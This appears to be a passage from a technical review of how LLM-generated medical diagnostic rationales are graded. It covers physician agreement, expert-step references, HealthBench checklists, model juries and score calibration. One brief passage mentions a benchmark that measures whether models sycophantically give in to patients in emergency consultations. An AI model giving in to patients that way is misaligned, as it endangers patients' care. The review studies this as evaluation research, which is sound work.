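| Graders per rationale | Reliability if 0.43 describes one grader | Reliability if 0.43 describes the average of two | Grading cost |
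|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.27 | $7,400 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | $14,800 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.69 | $44,400 |
| 11 | 0.89 | 0.81 | $81,400 |

The confidence interval is wide, so the true number could be anywhere from six to 20. Few studies come close to having that many graders, since the median in the MedJUDGE review by Li and colleagues was three human evaluators. The formula also assumes that graders make independent errors. If all eleven physicians share a mistaken belief about a disease, averaging their scores makes the wrong score look more certain.

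### Agreement on diagnoses and on quality

Physicians agree much more closely on whether a final diagnosis is correct. Besides the kappa of 0.93 for GPT-3.5's answers, Savage and colleagues report 0.98 for GPT-4's answers to the exam questions and 0.93 for its diagnoses of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. Kappa was 0.90 for the hospital records in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*. It was also 0.90 in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, where two raters agreed on 574 of 600 responses and disagreed mostly over synonyms or closely related terms.

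In these studies, the graders had the correct diagnosis and only needed to decide whether the model had named the same disease. A physician grading a rationale also has to decide what a good argument would have included and how much each omission matters.

Agreement can still be high on more complex questions if the criteria are narrow. *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management* had two evaluators grade advice about blood-thinning drugs around the time of surgery. They agreed perfectly on the criterion about stopping medication. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 for criteria with several score levels. The two scores fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint in only 12 of 1,903 pairs.

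Physicians agree much less when they make broad judgements of quality. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians rated notes with a standardized tool. Their agreement was 0.33 by Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When two of them compared the same pair of models, they preferred the same one 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

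*Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* had experts rate advice on pregnancy and contraception for women with rheumatic diseases. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.02 for the accuracy of Gemini's answers and −0.04 for DeepSeek's. These values indicate agreement no better than chance, but they may understate how closely the experts agreed if nearly all the scores were high.

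### Why physicians disagree

Physicians sometimes disagree for good reasons. Suppose a rationale for the hip patient gives fat embolism as the diagnosis and does not suggest a scan for a blood clot in the lung. One physician gives it 4 out of 5 because the petechiae make fat embolism much more likely. Another gives it 2 because a clot is common after hip surgery, can kill and is treatable. The average of 3 represents neither opinion. Reporting the split is more informative, especially when a minority of graders considers a rationale dangerous.

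Vague criteria can make physicians disagree even when they hold the same medical opinion. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* used a three-level rubric. A "partially correct" rationale leads to a conclusion but may skip steps or contain minor logical flaws. An "incorrect" one is severely flawed, "leading to an incorrect conclusion". The invented rationale that called fat embolism an infection fits neither definition, because its reasoning is severely flawed but its diagnosis is right. Two physicians could recognize the same errors in it and still choose different levels.

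When graders disagree, they can score a small sample, discuss their differences and add a rule to the rubric for each gap. If agreement then improves on new rationales, the rubric's wording was the problem. If the graders understand the rubric the same way and still differ, they probably hold different clinical opinions.

Carelessness is another cause of disagreement. In the study by Umerenkov and colleagues, for example, doctors overlooked invented symptoms. Researchers can estimate this kind of error by having physicians grade some of the same rationales again a few weeks later, since a physician who gives a different score the second time has usually not changed their medical opinion.

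Graders may also have different information. In VALID, a second panel rescored 30 of the model answers, and its reasoning scores had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the first panel's. The first panel had studied the patient's full record, but the second saw only the first panel's conclusions and the model's answer, so it could not check the model's claims against the record. With only 30 answers, the result is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from zero to about 0.6.

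A journal version of the MedHELM study, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026), attributes the modest agreement between clinicians to "the inherent subjectivity in clinical assessment". The study did not test this explanation against alternatives. Differences in how harshly clinicians grade can't be the main cause, because the researchers put each clinician's scores on a common scale before comparing them. Vague criteria remain a plausible cause. Clinicians graded every output in a benchmark on the same general criteria, and the researchers suggest that rubrics written for individual cases might work better.

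### The highest score an automated grader can reach

Li and colleagues argue that disagreement between experts limits how well LLM judges can perform. They found that on complex reasoning tasks, models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. On HealthBench, a test built from health conversations, agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between models and physicians and from 0.57 to 0.73 among physicians.

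There is a ceiling, but it is higher than the agreement between two physicians. A judge cannot predict a physician's random errors. If those errors are independent of the judge's, the limit is:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the physicians' scores)

MedHELM's estimated reliability for one clinician is 0.27, so even a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of only 0.52 with that clinician's. Two clinicians' scores would correlate with each other at just 0.27, because both sets contain errors. Averaging the scores of two clinicians raises the limit for a perfect judge to 0.66, and averaging those of eleven raises it to 0.90. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 could therefore be excellent if it was compared with one physician, or mediocre if it was compared with a large panel.

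In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten language models agreed with a panel of seven physicians at least as well as a single physician did. The task was to decide whether particular facts appeared in summaries of patients' hospital stays. The jury's kappa with the panel's majority vote was 0.81 (95% confidence interval, 0.66 to 0.92), and a single physician's was 0.67 (0.49 to 0.83). The intervals overlap, so the jury may not be better than one physician. Finding a fact in a summary is also a narrower task than grading an argument.

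The same reasoning weakens Bedi and colleagues' conclusion in MedHELM that the jury agreed with clinicians more closely than clinicians agreed with each other, 0.47 to 0.43. The paper compared the jury with an average of clinicians' scores, which contains less random error than one clinician's. Converting 0.47 to an ordinary correlation gives about 0.31, against a limit of 0.66 for the average of two clinicians. Dividing 0.31 by 0.66 suggests that the jury's scores would correlate at about 0.47 with a perfectly reliable consensus, compared with 0.52 for one clinician's. The confidence intervals are wide, so these numbers show at most that the jury did about as well as a single clinician.

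When physicians agree poorly, matching them is also a weak test of an automated grader. BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is to a reference answer, had an ICC of 0.44 with the MedHELM clinicians. That is slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other, although BERTScore doesn't check whether a medical claim is true. An LLM judge can still fail to match physicians who often disagree. In the study of discharge notes, the judge chose the same model as a physician only 46% to 58% of the time, less often than any two physicians agreed with each other.

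The square-root limit accounts only for random errors. Physicians can also agree on a wrong answer, and then a judge loses marks for being right. In VALID, senior specialists reviewed the 20 cases in which the models' consensus differed most from the original panel's diagnosis. The researchers report evidence from these reviews that the models had done better than the panels. The senior specialists could see both diagnoses, and 20 cases chosen for extreme disagreement are weak evidence about the other 280. But on some of the 20, a judge that agreed perfectly with the original panel would probably have marked a correct diagnosis as wrong.

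## Grading against reasoning steps and checklists written by experts

The cheapest automated graders measure how closely the wording of a rationale resembles a reference rationale. One of the oldest, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. In a common version:

ROUGE-L = 2 × length of the shared series / (words in the reference + words in the rationale)

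Suppose the reference for the hip patient contains the sentence "Fat embolism is likely because the patient has petechiae." Two models might write:

- "Fat embolism is not likely because the patient has petechiae." This contains all nine words of the reference, so it scores 2 × 9 / (9 + 10) = 0.95.
- "Pinpoint bleeding under the skin suggests that marrow fat has entered her vessels." The longest shared series is "fat" and "has", so it scores 2 × 2 / (9 + 13) = 0.18.

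The first sentence contradicts the reference, and the second restates it.

BERTScore represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context. It can therefore give some credit for synonyms, but it still compares the texts word by word. Nine of the ten words in the negated sentence, all except "not", have close matches in the reference, so the sentence can still score well.

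Zhou and colleagues tested BERTScore, ROUGE-L and three similar measures on the rationales that twelve models wrote for MedThink-Bench. Med42-70B had the highest average BERTScore, though experts ranked it last, and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B had the lowest, though it was one of the three best at reasoning. They point out that models often repeat details from the question, which makes a rationale look like the reference whether or not its argument is sound.

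### MedThink-Bench: one step at a time

An LLM judge can compare meanings instead of words. For MedThink-Bench, experts chose 500 multi-step reasoning questions from ten public datasets. Two physicians wrote out the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled disagreements.

The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the whole rationale and one expert step. It decides whether the rationale supports that step, then does the same for the next one. The score is the share of steps it finds:

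score = expert steps that the rationale supports / all expert steps

Because the judge compares each step with the whole rationale, a model can make its points in any order and in its own words.

In one example question, a 62-year-old man has been in hospital for a week after a stroke when he develops a fever and a cough that brings up pus. An X-ray shows a new shadow on the right lung. Llama-3.3-70B chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the microorganism most likely to be the cause, but the correct answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*.

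| Expert step | In Llama's rationale? |
|---|---|
| The fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection | Yes |
| These symptoms and X-ray findings, a week after admission, suggest pneumonia acquired in hospital | Yes |
| In patients like this one, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause | No |

The rationale scores 2 out of 3 despite the wrong answer. Partial credit is reasonable, since a physician could use the first two steps. But all three steps count equally, even though only the third answers the question and would guide the choice of antibiotic.

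The rationale also calls a white cell count of 8,900 "slightly elevated", when that is within the normal range, and it loses no marks for the mistake. The reference may contain an error too, which a judge that follows it would repeat. Its third step describes the pneumonia as early-onset, a label that physicians usually reserve for the first four days in hospital.

### How much does the reference help?

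Zhou and colleagues compared each automated grader with experts. The correlations below vary with the model that wrote the rationales. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the twelve models agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| Grader | Correlation with experts' scores | Kendall's tau with experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
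| Judge without them | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Text-similarity measures | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

Without the expert steps, the judge had to estimate how many steps a question required and how many of them the rationale contained. Its average scores for the twelve models were far too high, ranging from 0.82 to 0.91, while the experts' ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. With the steps, the judge's averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.77.

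This comparison probably overstates how well the reference-based judge performs. The experts who graded the rationales had also written the reference steps. According to one passage in the paper, they counted the steps they considered necessary; according to another, they checked for the steps already written. If they did the latter, the experts and the judge worked from the same list. The high correlation would then show that a judge can find listed points in a text, which is easier than deciding whether an argument is sound.

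Disease diagnosis is only one of the benchmark's ten domains, which also include pharmacology, public health, and policy and ethics. The reported correlations combine all ten, so the correlation for diagnostic rationales alone could be higher or lower.

Scores also depend on which model acts as the judge. When Zhou and colleagues had ten models grade the same rationales written by Llama-3.3-70B, the larger judges gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave averages between 0.70 and 0.89. Rewording the instructions for GPT-4o-mini made little difference, with averages between 0.54 and 0.57.

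Even a capable judge made mistakes. On average, experts agreed with 85% of its positive verdicts, and it found 84% of what they had marked as correct. It once wrongly gave credit for an idea that the model had considered and later rejected. Such mistakes could be more common in long reasoning traces, which contain many abandoned ideas.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that specific facts help a judge. The study used 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing a plausible falsehood, and measured how often a judge scored the correct one higher, counting ties as half. With a general rubric that asked, for example, whether the answer was medically accurate, the small model Qwen3-14B reached 58% and the stronger GPT-4.1 reached 79%. With rubrics that listed facts specific to each question, they reached 79% and 83%. The weaker judge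 gained more because it no longer had to supply the medical knowledge itself.

A model can cover a high share of the reasoning steps and still answer most questions incorrectly. The experts gave MedGemma-27B the highest reasoning score, 0.76, but it answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly, 69%, but had a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to wrong answers with partly valid reasoning and right answers with flawed reasoning. Longer rationales may also score higher, because they have more chances to match a step and lose no points for wrong or irrelevant statements.

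### HealthBench: points for and against

A checklist can include errors to avoid as well as points to make. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 simulated health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or incorrect content. An LLM judge decides whether a response meets each one:

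score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

Here is an invented checklist for the hip patient, applied to a rationale that makes some good points but calls fat embolism an infection:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends oxygen immediately | +10 | Yes |
| Names fat embolism as the leading diagnosis | +8 | Yes |
| Considers a blood clot in the lung | +7 | No |
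| Cites the petechiae as evidence | +5 | Yes |
| Describes fat embolism as an infection | −8 | Yes |

The rationale earns 10 + 8 + 5 − 8 = 15 of 30 points, a score of 0.50. If the physician who wrote the checklist had not thought of the last criterion, the same rationale would earn 23 points, a score of 0.77.

HealthBench compared judges with physicians by macro-F1. The F1 for a verdict ("met" or "not met") is twice the number of times both graders gave it, divided by the sum of the times each grader gave it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. In the earlier pass-or-fail table, where the graders agreed on 90 of 100 rationales, F1 is 2 × 85 / (90 + 90) = 0.94 for passes and 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 0.50 for failures, so macro-F1 is 0.72. Random guessing gives about 0.5 at best.

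GPT-4.1, the standard HealthBench judge, reached 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 responses and got 0.707. Both scores are near the top of the range for agreement between physicians, which Li and colleagues put at 0.57 to 0.73. But the judge in the pass-or-fail table had a similar score and still passed half of the bad rationales, so a judge can match a typical physician on this measure and miss many failures.

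The check also covered only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* graded Google's AI-written search summaries with HealthBench checklists, and 85% of the criteria it used were specific to one conversation.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, tested judges on criteria for individual cases. They adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine, and two physicians independently graded responses against the criteria. The physicians' macro-F1 with each other was 0.76. Nine judge configurations scored between 0.80 and 0.85 against the physicians' final verdicts. This comparison favors the judges, because the final verdicts came after a further review that had removed some individual errors. The best judge was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, with its reasoning turned off. GPT-6.1-Sol, a much larger commercial model, scored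 lowest.

A judge can also rank models much as physicians do while scoring them more strictly. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared GPT-5.1 with a judge that the benchmark's developers had aligned with physicians. The two judges ranked the models similarly, but GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for every model, so scores from different judges are not interchangeable.

### Harder cases and whole investigations

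Several other 2026 benchmarks follow HealthBench. HealthBench Professional, also from OpenAI, has 525 tasks that physicians wrote about their own work, such as reasoning through a differential. LiveMedBench keeps adding real cases from online consultations, and a model writes the grading criteria.

A smaller study shows why the weights matter. Ismail (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, used five difficult cases with 184 criteria, which clinicians derived from a reference answer they had written. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 80% to 90% of the least important criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 were not met by any model. An unweighted count would partly hide this pattern, although five cases chosen for difficulty can't show how common it is. Three LLM judges matched the expert verdicts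 on 93% to 95% of the criteria.

Physicians can also write checklists for how an investigation unfolds, which MAI-DxO's benchmark did not grade. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated clinic in which a model orders tests one at a time before giving a final diagnosis. A second model, trained on hospital records, generates the test results. For 399 cases, senior physicians wrote weighted criteria for the important steps in the investigation, about 3,300 in total or roughly eight per case.

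The researchers trained their own model, DiagAgent, in this clinic. On cases from outside its training source, it diagnosed 63.8% correctly and Claude 4 Sonnet diagnosed 60.1%. Their checklist scores were much further apart, at 50.3 and 39.1, which showed a difference in how the models investigated patients that diagnostic accuracy barely captured. But unlike Claude, DiagAgent had been trained on much of what the checklist measures, because its training rewarded it for ordering relevant tests.

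### A sound argument can lose points

Suppose the reference for the hip patient has three steps: bone surgery can release marrow fat, petechiae are typical of fat embolism, and a blood clot would not explain the petechiae. A rationale based instead on the classic combination of breathlessness, confusion and petechiae would be a good argument for fat embolism, but it would score 0.33 because it contains only one of the three steps. Experts could write several acceptable lines of reasoning for each case, but that would cost more. They could also let the judge accept alternatives, but the score would then depend on the judge's own medical opinion again.

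Hisada and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a patient has sudden chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 advised calling 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not driving. The response scored 0.51 against a direct Japanese translation of the original checklist, partly because that checklist required a Brazilian emergency number. It scored 0.84 against the version adapted to Japan, although only four of the 25 verdicts changed.

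Across all 18 models, the adapted checklists raised the average score by only 0.027, and the ranking stayed similar. But in consultations where the patient said exactly the same things, 17.7% of verdicts changed when the criterion was reworded, compared with 7.3% when unchanged criteria were regraded. An imperfect checklist may be good enough to compare models but still grade a particular response unfairly.

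More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from HealthBench's original criteria. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid advice. One checklist both gave 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for it, probably because several physicians had contributed without reconciling their views.

### A dangerous error may cost nothing

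Farrow and colleagues tested whether checklists catch mistakes. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three benchmarks, and another model added one clinical error to each answer while leaving the rest almost unchanged. A judge then graded both versions with the same checklist. The score stayed the same for 57.7% of the pairs on HealthBench, 76.6% on LiveMedBench, and 89.2% on HealthBench Professional, whose checklists average only about two criteria.

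The results on HealthBench depended on the type of error:

| Inserted error | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 19.0% | 66.8% | 14.2% |

A checklist is most likely to catch errors its author expected. Physicians can anticipate that a model may fail to send a patient to hospital, but they can't list every wrong dose or disease a model might add. This is a serious weakness for grading diagnostic rationales, since even a wrong diagnosis lowered the score in fewer than a third of cases.

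Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and they were unanimous about wrong doses. One altered answer about a child's ear infection suggested aspirin for pain, although aspirin can cause a dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome in children. The percentages show that a high score is weak evidence that an answer is free of errors, but they don't show how often real errors go undetected, because inserted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally.

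MedThink-Bench is probably at least as vulnerable, because it has no negative points. An added error can lower a response's score only if the judge decides that it undermines one of the expert steps. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not assess potential harm.

Farrow and colleagues had a model break each answer into separate claims and check them against web searches. They ran this on 380 pairs whose checklist scores had been tied. The model picked out the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. But it also marked claims as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the warnings may have been right. Either way, a physician would have to check warnings on more than half of the original answers.

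### How many models must a reference grade to pay for itself?

With expert references, physicians do most of their work before any model has answered. If physicians could otherwise grade without a reference, writing one saves time only after enough models have used it:

break-even number of models = physician minutes to write one reference / physician minutes to grade one rationale

Both figures include every physician involved. The number of cases cancels out because each extra case requires one more reference, plus one more rationale from every model.

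The formula leaves out the cost of running the judge, which is tiny. The journal version of Zhou's paper, published online in December 2025, confirms that the expert grading time given earlier is an average per model. It also adds a faster judge, GPT-4o-mini, which graded one model's 500 rationales in 51.8 minutes (about six seconds each) for $0.80. The 311 minutes reported earlier were for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B running on the researchers' own server.

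In the example budget from the previous section, physicians spend 40 minutes writing a reference and 16.8 minutes grading a rationale, including time spent on disagreements. The break-even point is 40 / 16.8 = 2.4 models, so references save physicians' time once at least three models are graded. The table gives the break-even point for other assumed writing times, rounded up to whole models.

| Physician time per reference | Two graders and disagreements (16.8 minutes) | One grader (7.4 minutes) |
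|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (correcting a model's draft) | 1 | 2 |
| 40 minutes | 3 | 6 |
| 120 minutes | 8 | 17 |

Checking the judge against physicians' grades raises the figures in the table, by one each if physicians grade all of one model's rationales. If human graders would need the references anyway, as the example budget assumed, writing them for the judge adds no work. The judge then saves physician time from the first model, or from the second if physicians check it this way.

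Zhou and colleagues do not report how long their references took to write. Grading all twelve models by hand took about 12 × 7.4 = 89 minutes per question, so the references saved time within that study if the physicians wrote each one in less time than that, which seems likely for a list of a few steps.

Models can reduce writing time by drafting the criteria. For JHealthBench-L, GPT-5.5 proposed a Japanese version of each HealthBench criterion, with sources. Specialists accepted 81% of the proposals, rewrote 4% of the criteria from scratch, and mostly used the direct translation for the rest. Two other physicians then approved 94% of the criteria without changes. The model was good at replacing drug names and guidelines, but physicians had to remove duplicates and correct the weights. The model also started from criteria that physicians had already written, so the results don't show that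 it could decide what a good answer needs. Physicians who review a draft may also not notice what is missing from it.

The calculation also holds only if references stay valid. Physicians will have to revise some of the criteria in JHealthBench-L when Japan updates its 2025 guidelines for high blood pressure or its vaccination policy. Publishing a reference spreads its cost over more users but can also make it useful for less time, because new models may learn it in training. Zhou and colleagues found signs that MedGemma-27B had memorized 25% of their questions. Reasoning scores barely changed on a subset without such signs, probably because the expert steps were new, but the researchers have since put those steps online.

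## Panels of models adjusted to match physicians' scores

An LLM judge with an expert reference can still grade too strictly or miss a particular kind of mistake. Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by combining several judges into a jury, so that one model's peculiarities count for less, and by calibrating judges on a sample of rationales that physicians have also graded. Two 2026 studies calibrated judges of diagnostic reasoning. VALID, the South African hospital study, adjusted the scores of a three-model jury, and AI Consilium adjusted the instructions given to a single judge.

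### How a jury reaches a score

Each judge grades the rationale from the same prompt without seeing the others' scores, and a fixed rule combines the results. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed drawing the judges from different model families. On six datasets, their panel of smaller models did better than one large judge, showed less bias toward related models, and cost less than a seventh as much.

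The rule matters when judges disagree. Suppose five judges grade the rationale that names fat embolism but calls it an infection, and the pass mark is 4:

| Judge | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The rationale fails if the scores are averaged, because the mean is 3.6, but it passes by majority vote, four to one. It also passes with a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, giving 4.0. Trimming removes a faulty score if judge E misread its instructions, but it removes the only correct score if E was the only judge to detect that fat embolism is not an infection. A rule that uses only the scores cannot distinguish these cases, because the five scores are the same in both.

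For ClinDEF, the benchmark of simulated consultations, Tang and colleagues had five model judges from five developers score each consultation on seven dimensions worth 100 points in total. These include 20 points for supporting every conclusion with evidence, 10 for the differential and 30 for the final diagnosis. For each dimension, the researchers used a trimmed mean, dropping the highest and lowest scores and averaging the other three. The results correlated with the scores of three human experts at 0.80 to 0.87. If those correlations are for the total score, they probably overstate agreement on the reasoning, because nearly a third of the points depend on the final diagnosis, which graders find easier to agree on.

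The argument for trimming is that faulty judges can pull a plain average arbitrarily far from the right answer, as *RoPoLL* (2026) shows mathematically. On a scale from 1 to 5, however, one judge out of three can move the average by at most about 1.33 points, which is still enough to turn a fail into a pass.

Mistakes that the judges share are harder to deal with. Suppose each judge's scores have a correlation of r with physicians' scores and c with every other judge's, and all the judges spread their scores equally widely. For the average of k judges:

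jury's correlation with physicians = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × c))

If r is 0.62 and c is 0.7, three judges reach 0.69, and adding more could not raise this above 0.74. If c is 0.4, three judges reach 0.80. Adding judges therefore helps much more when they make different mistakes.

*SycoEval-EM* (2026) gives a medical example of a shared blind spot. It tested whether models give in to patients in simulated emergency consultations, and a jury of three judges voted on each conversation. The majority vote matched two clinicians almost perfectly on whether the model had given in, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94. But one clinician labelled 5% of the 95 conversations as "avoidance" and the other labelled 11%, while the jury never assigned that label.

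### VALID: three models grade 3,334 diagnoses

VALID's specialist panels scored one model's answer for each of 300 patients, along with 30 of the ward doctors' own diagnoses. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three models, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, grade 3,334 diagnoses, including the same 330.

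Each juror gave four scores from 1 to 5, for the diagnosis, the differential, the clinical reasoning and the risk of treating the patient based on that diagnosis. The researchers reversed the risk score so that a higher number means a safer diagnosis. The jury's score is the average of the three jurors' scores. The jurors worked from the panel's diagnoses and reasoning and did not see the patient's record. The companion paper, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, states that they did not see the panel's reasoning either. This is probably a mistake, because the paper defines the reasoning score as how well an answer matches that reasoning.

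The table compares the jury's rank correlation with the first panel's scores to that of the second human panel, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Score | Jury and first panel | Second panel and first panel |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 (0.62 to 0.74) | 0.40 (0.07 to 0.67) |
| Differential | 0.52 (0.43 to 0.61) | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.49) |
| Reasoning | 0.66 (0.58 to 0.72) | 0.31 (−0.11 to 0.61) |
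| Safety | 0.52 (0.43 to 0.61) | 0.29 (−0.09 to 0.59) |

The second panel scored only 30 answers, but the small sample does not explain the whole gap for reasoning. Rouillard and colleagues repeated the comparison on those 30 answers, redrawing the sample 1,000 times, and the jury had the higher correlation for the reasoning score 99.7% of the time. For the diagnosis score, the jury's correlation was higher 76% of the time, which is much weaker evidence.

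A more serious limitation is that the second panel, like the jury, had no case records. The 0.31 therefore does not show how well two panels would agree if both had studied the patient, which VALID did not measure. The result supports only the narrower claim that, on this sample, the models were better than physicians at comparing an answer with a written reference.

The jury was also only slightly better than its individual members. For reasoning, each juror's scores had a correlation of between 0.59 and 0.64 with the panel's, compared with 0.66 for the jurors' averaged scores. Most of the benefit came from using a capable model with a reference, and relatively little from using three models.

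The jurors may not have graded reasoning separately from the diagnosis. Their scores for diagnosis, reasoning and safety correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.88, somewhat higher than the first panel's 0.68 to 0.77. In the companion paper's results for ten models, the diagnosis and reasoning scores never differed by three points or more. The rationale that calls fat embolism an infection should get 5 for its diagnosis and 1 or 2 for its reasoning, a gap of at least three points. Either the models almost never wrote such a rationale, or the jury did not penalize it enough. If the jury did not penalize it enough, a correlation of 0.66 for reasoning partly reflects the jurors' ability to recognize a correct diagnosis.

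### Severe errors and self-preference

An average can hide dangerous mistakes, so Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe errors. A grader made a severe error when the first panel gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and that grader scored it at least three points higher. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the diagnoses that the first panel considered harmful, compared with 16.7% for the second panel. The researchers estimated a 96% probability that the jury's true rate is lower than the second panel's.

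The evidence for this is thin. The jury's 4.2% error rate corresponds to four errors among 95 harmful diagnoses, but the second panel's sample was so small that its 16.7% must be one error in six or two in twelve. One changed verdict would have moved the panel's rate by 17 or 8 points. The jury also had the advantage of being strict, since its safety scores averaged 0.93 points below the first panel's and it was therefore less likely to give a dangerous diagnosis a high score. The 4.2% was calculated before calibration, which raises the jury's scores.

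Averaging did little to prevent severe errors, because the jurors tended to make them on the same diagnoses. At least one juror made a severe error on eight diagnoses, and a majority did on five of those. The severe error rate for o3 alone was 3.2%, slightly lower than the jury's.

Some of the disagreements were not due to flaws in the jury. In one case, the jury gave a low safety score for missing tuberculosis, but the model had listed it. In another, the jury rated the diagnosis as risky because younger stroke patients need different care, but it did not have the patient's age.

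The researchers also tested for self-preference by comparing the scores jurors gave to answers from their own company's models with the scores they gave to other answers, accounting for differences between cases and between jurors. Answers from the same company scored at most 0.041 points higher on average than other answers, and every confidence interval included zero. For the diagnosis score, the interval ran from almost exactly 0 to 0.082.

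This rules out a large preference but not a small one. Since only one juror in three could favor a given company, a preference of 0.082 would raise the jury's score by about 0.03 points. That could reorder closely ranked models, because second and sixth place in the companion paper's main ranking are only 0.07 points apart. The test also compares companies only with each other, so it would not detect a preference shared by all three jurors for a language model's text over a physician's notes. Such a preference would matter when the jury compares models with the ward's doctors.

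### Correcting strict scores with isotonic regression

The jury's scores were 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than the panel's, depending on the scale, and the jurors rarely gave a 5. Other judges have different biases. In *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, physicians marked 77% of rubric criteria as met. GPT-5's figure was nearly 19 percentage points lower, while the largest open models marked more criteria as met than the physicians did. A correction that works for one judge may move another's scores further from the physicians'.

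VALID used isotonic regression, which replaces each of a judge's scores with the average score that physicians gave to the same items, on the condition that a higher judge's score never leads to a lower corrected one. Here is an invented sample of 50 rationales that both a judge and physicians have scored:

| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rationales | 10 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
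| Physicians' average | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Corrected score | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The physicians' averages mostly rise with the judge's scores, but they fall from 3.3 to 3.0 between the judge's 2 and 3. The method merges those two groups and gives both their combined average:

(20 × 3.3 + 10 × 3.0) / 30 = 3.2

Among all corrections that keep the order, this one has the smallest total squared error. It also makes the judge's average on the sample equal the physicians'. In the example, the judge's average rises from 2.44 to 3.28. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) relies on this equality when it uses the method to estimate a system's overall quality.

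Isotonic regression can raise low scores by more than high ones, whereas a straight-line correction has to shift or stretch all scores by the same rule. It needs only a few hundred physician grades. Rouillard and colleagues fitted 12 corrections, one for each juror on each scale, using the 330 diagnoses that the first panel had scored. To check the result, they split the sample into five parts and tested the corrections on each part after fitting them on the other four. Correcting the jury's average directly worked about as well.

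Calibration removed the average offset. For reasoning, the root mean squared error, which measures typical error but gives large errors extra weight, fell from 1.50 to 1.05 points. The rank correlation stayed about the same, at 0.63, because the corrections hardly changed the order of the scores.

An error of 1.05 is easier to interpret next to a grader who gives every answer the panel's average score. With a correlation of 0.63, that grader's error would be about:

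1.05 / √(1 − 0.63²) = 1.35 points

Before calibration, the jury's reasoning scores were further from the panel's than a constant score would have been, but after calibration they were about a fifth closer.

Isotonic regression uses only the judge's score, so it can't correct the judge's mistake about a particular rationale. If the judge in the example gives a 4 to the rationale that describes fat embolism as an infection, calibration raises the score to 4.5. It also can't correct a preference for long answers, because a long bad answer may get the same score as a short good one. *Causal Judge Evaluation* addresses this preference by adding response length to the calibration, which improved its rankings.

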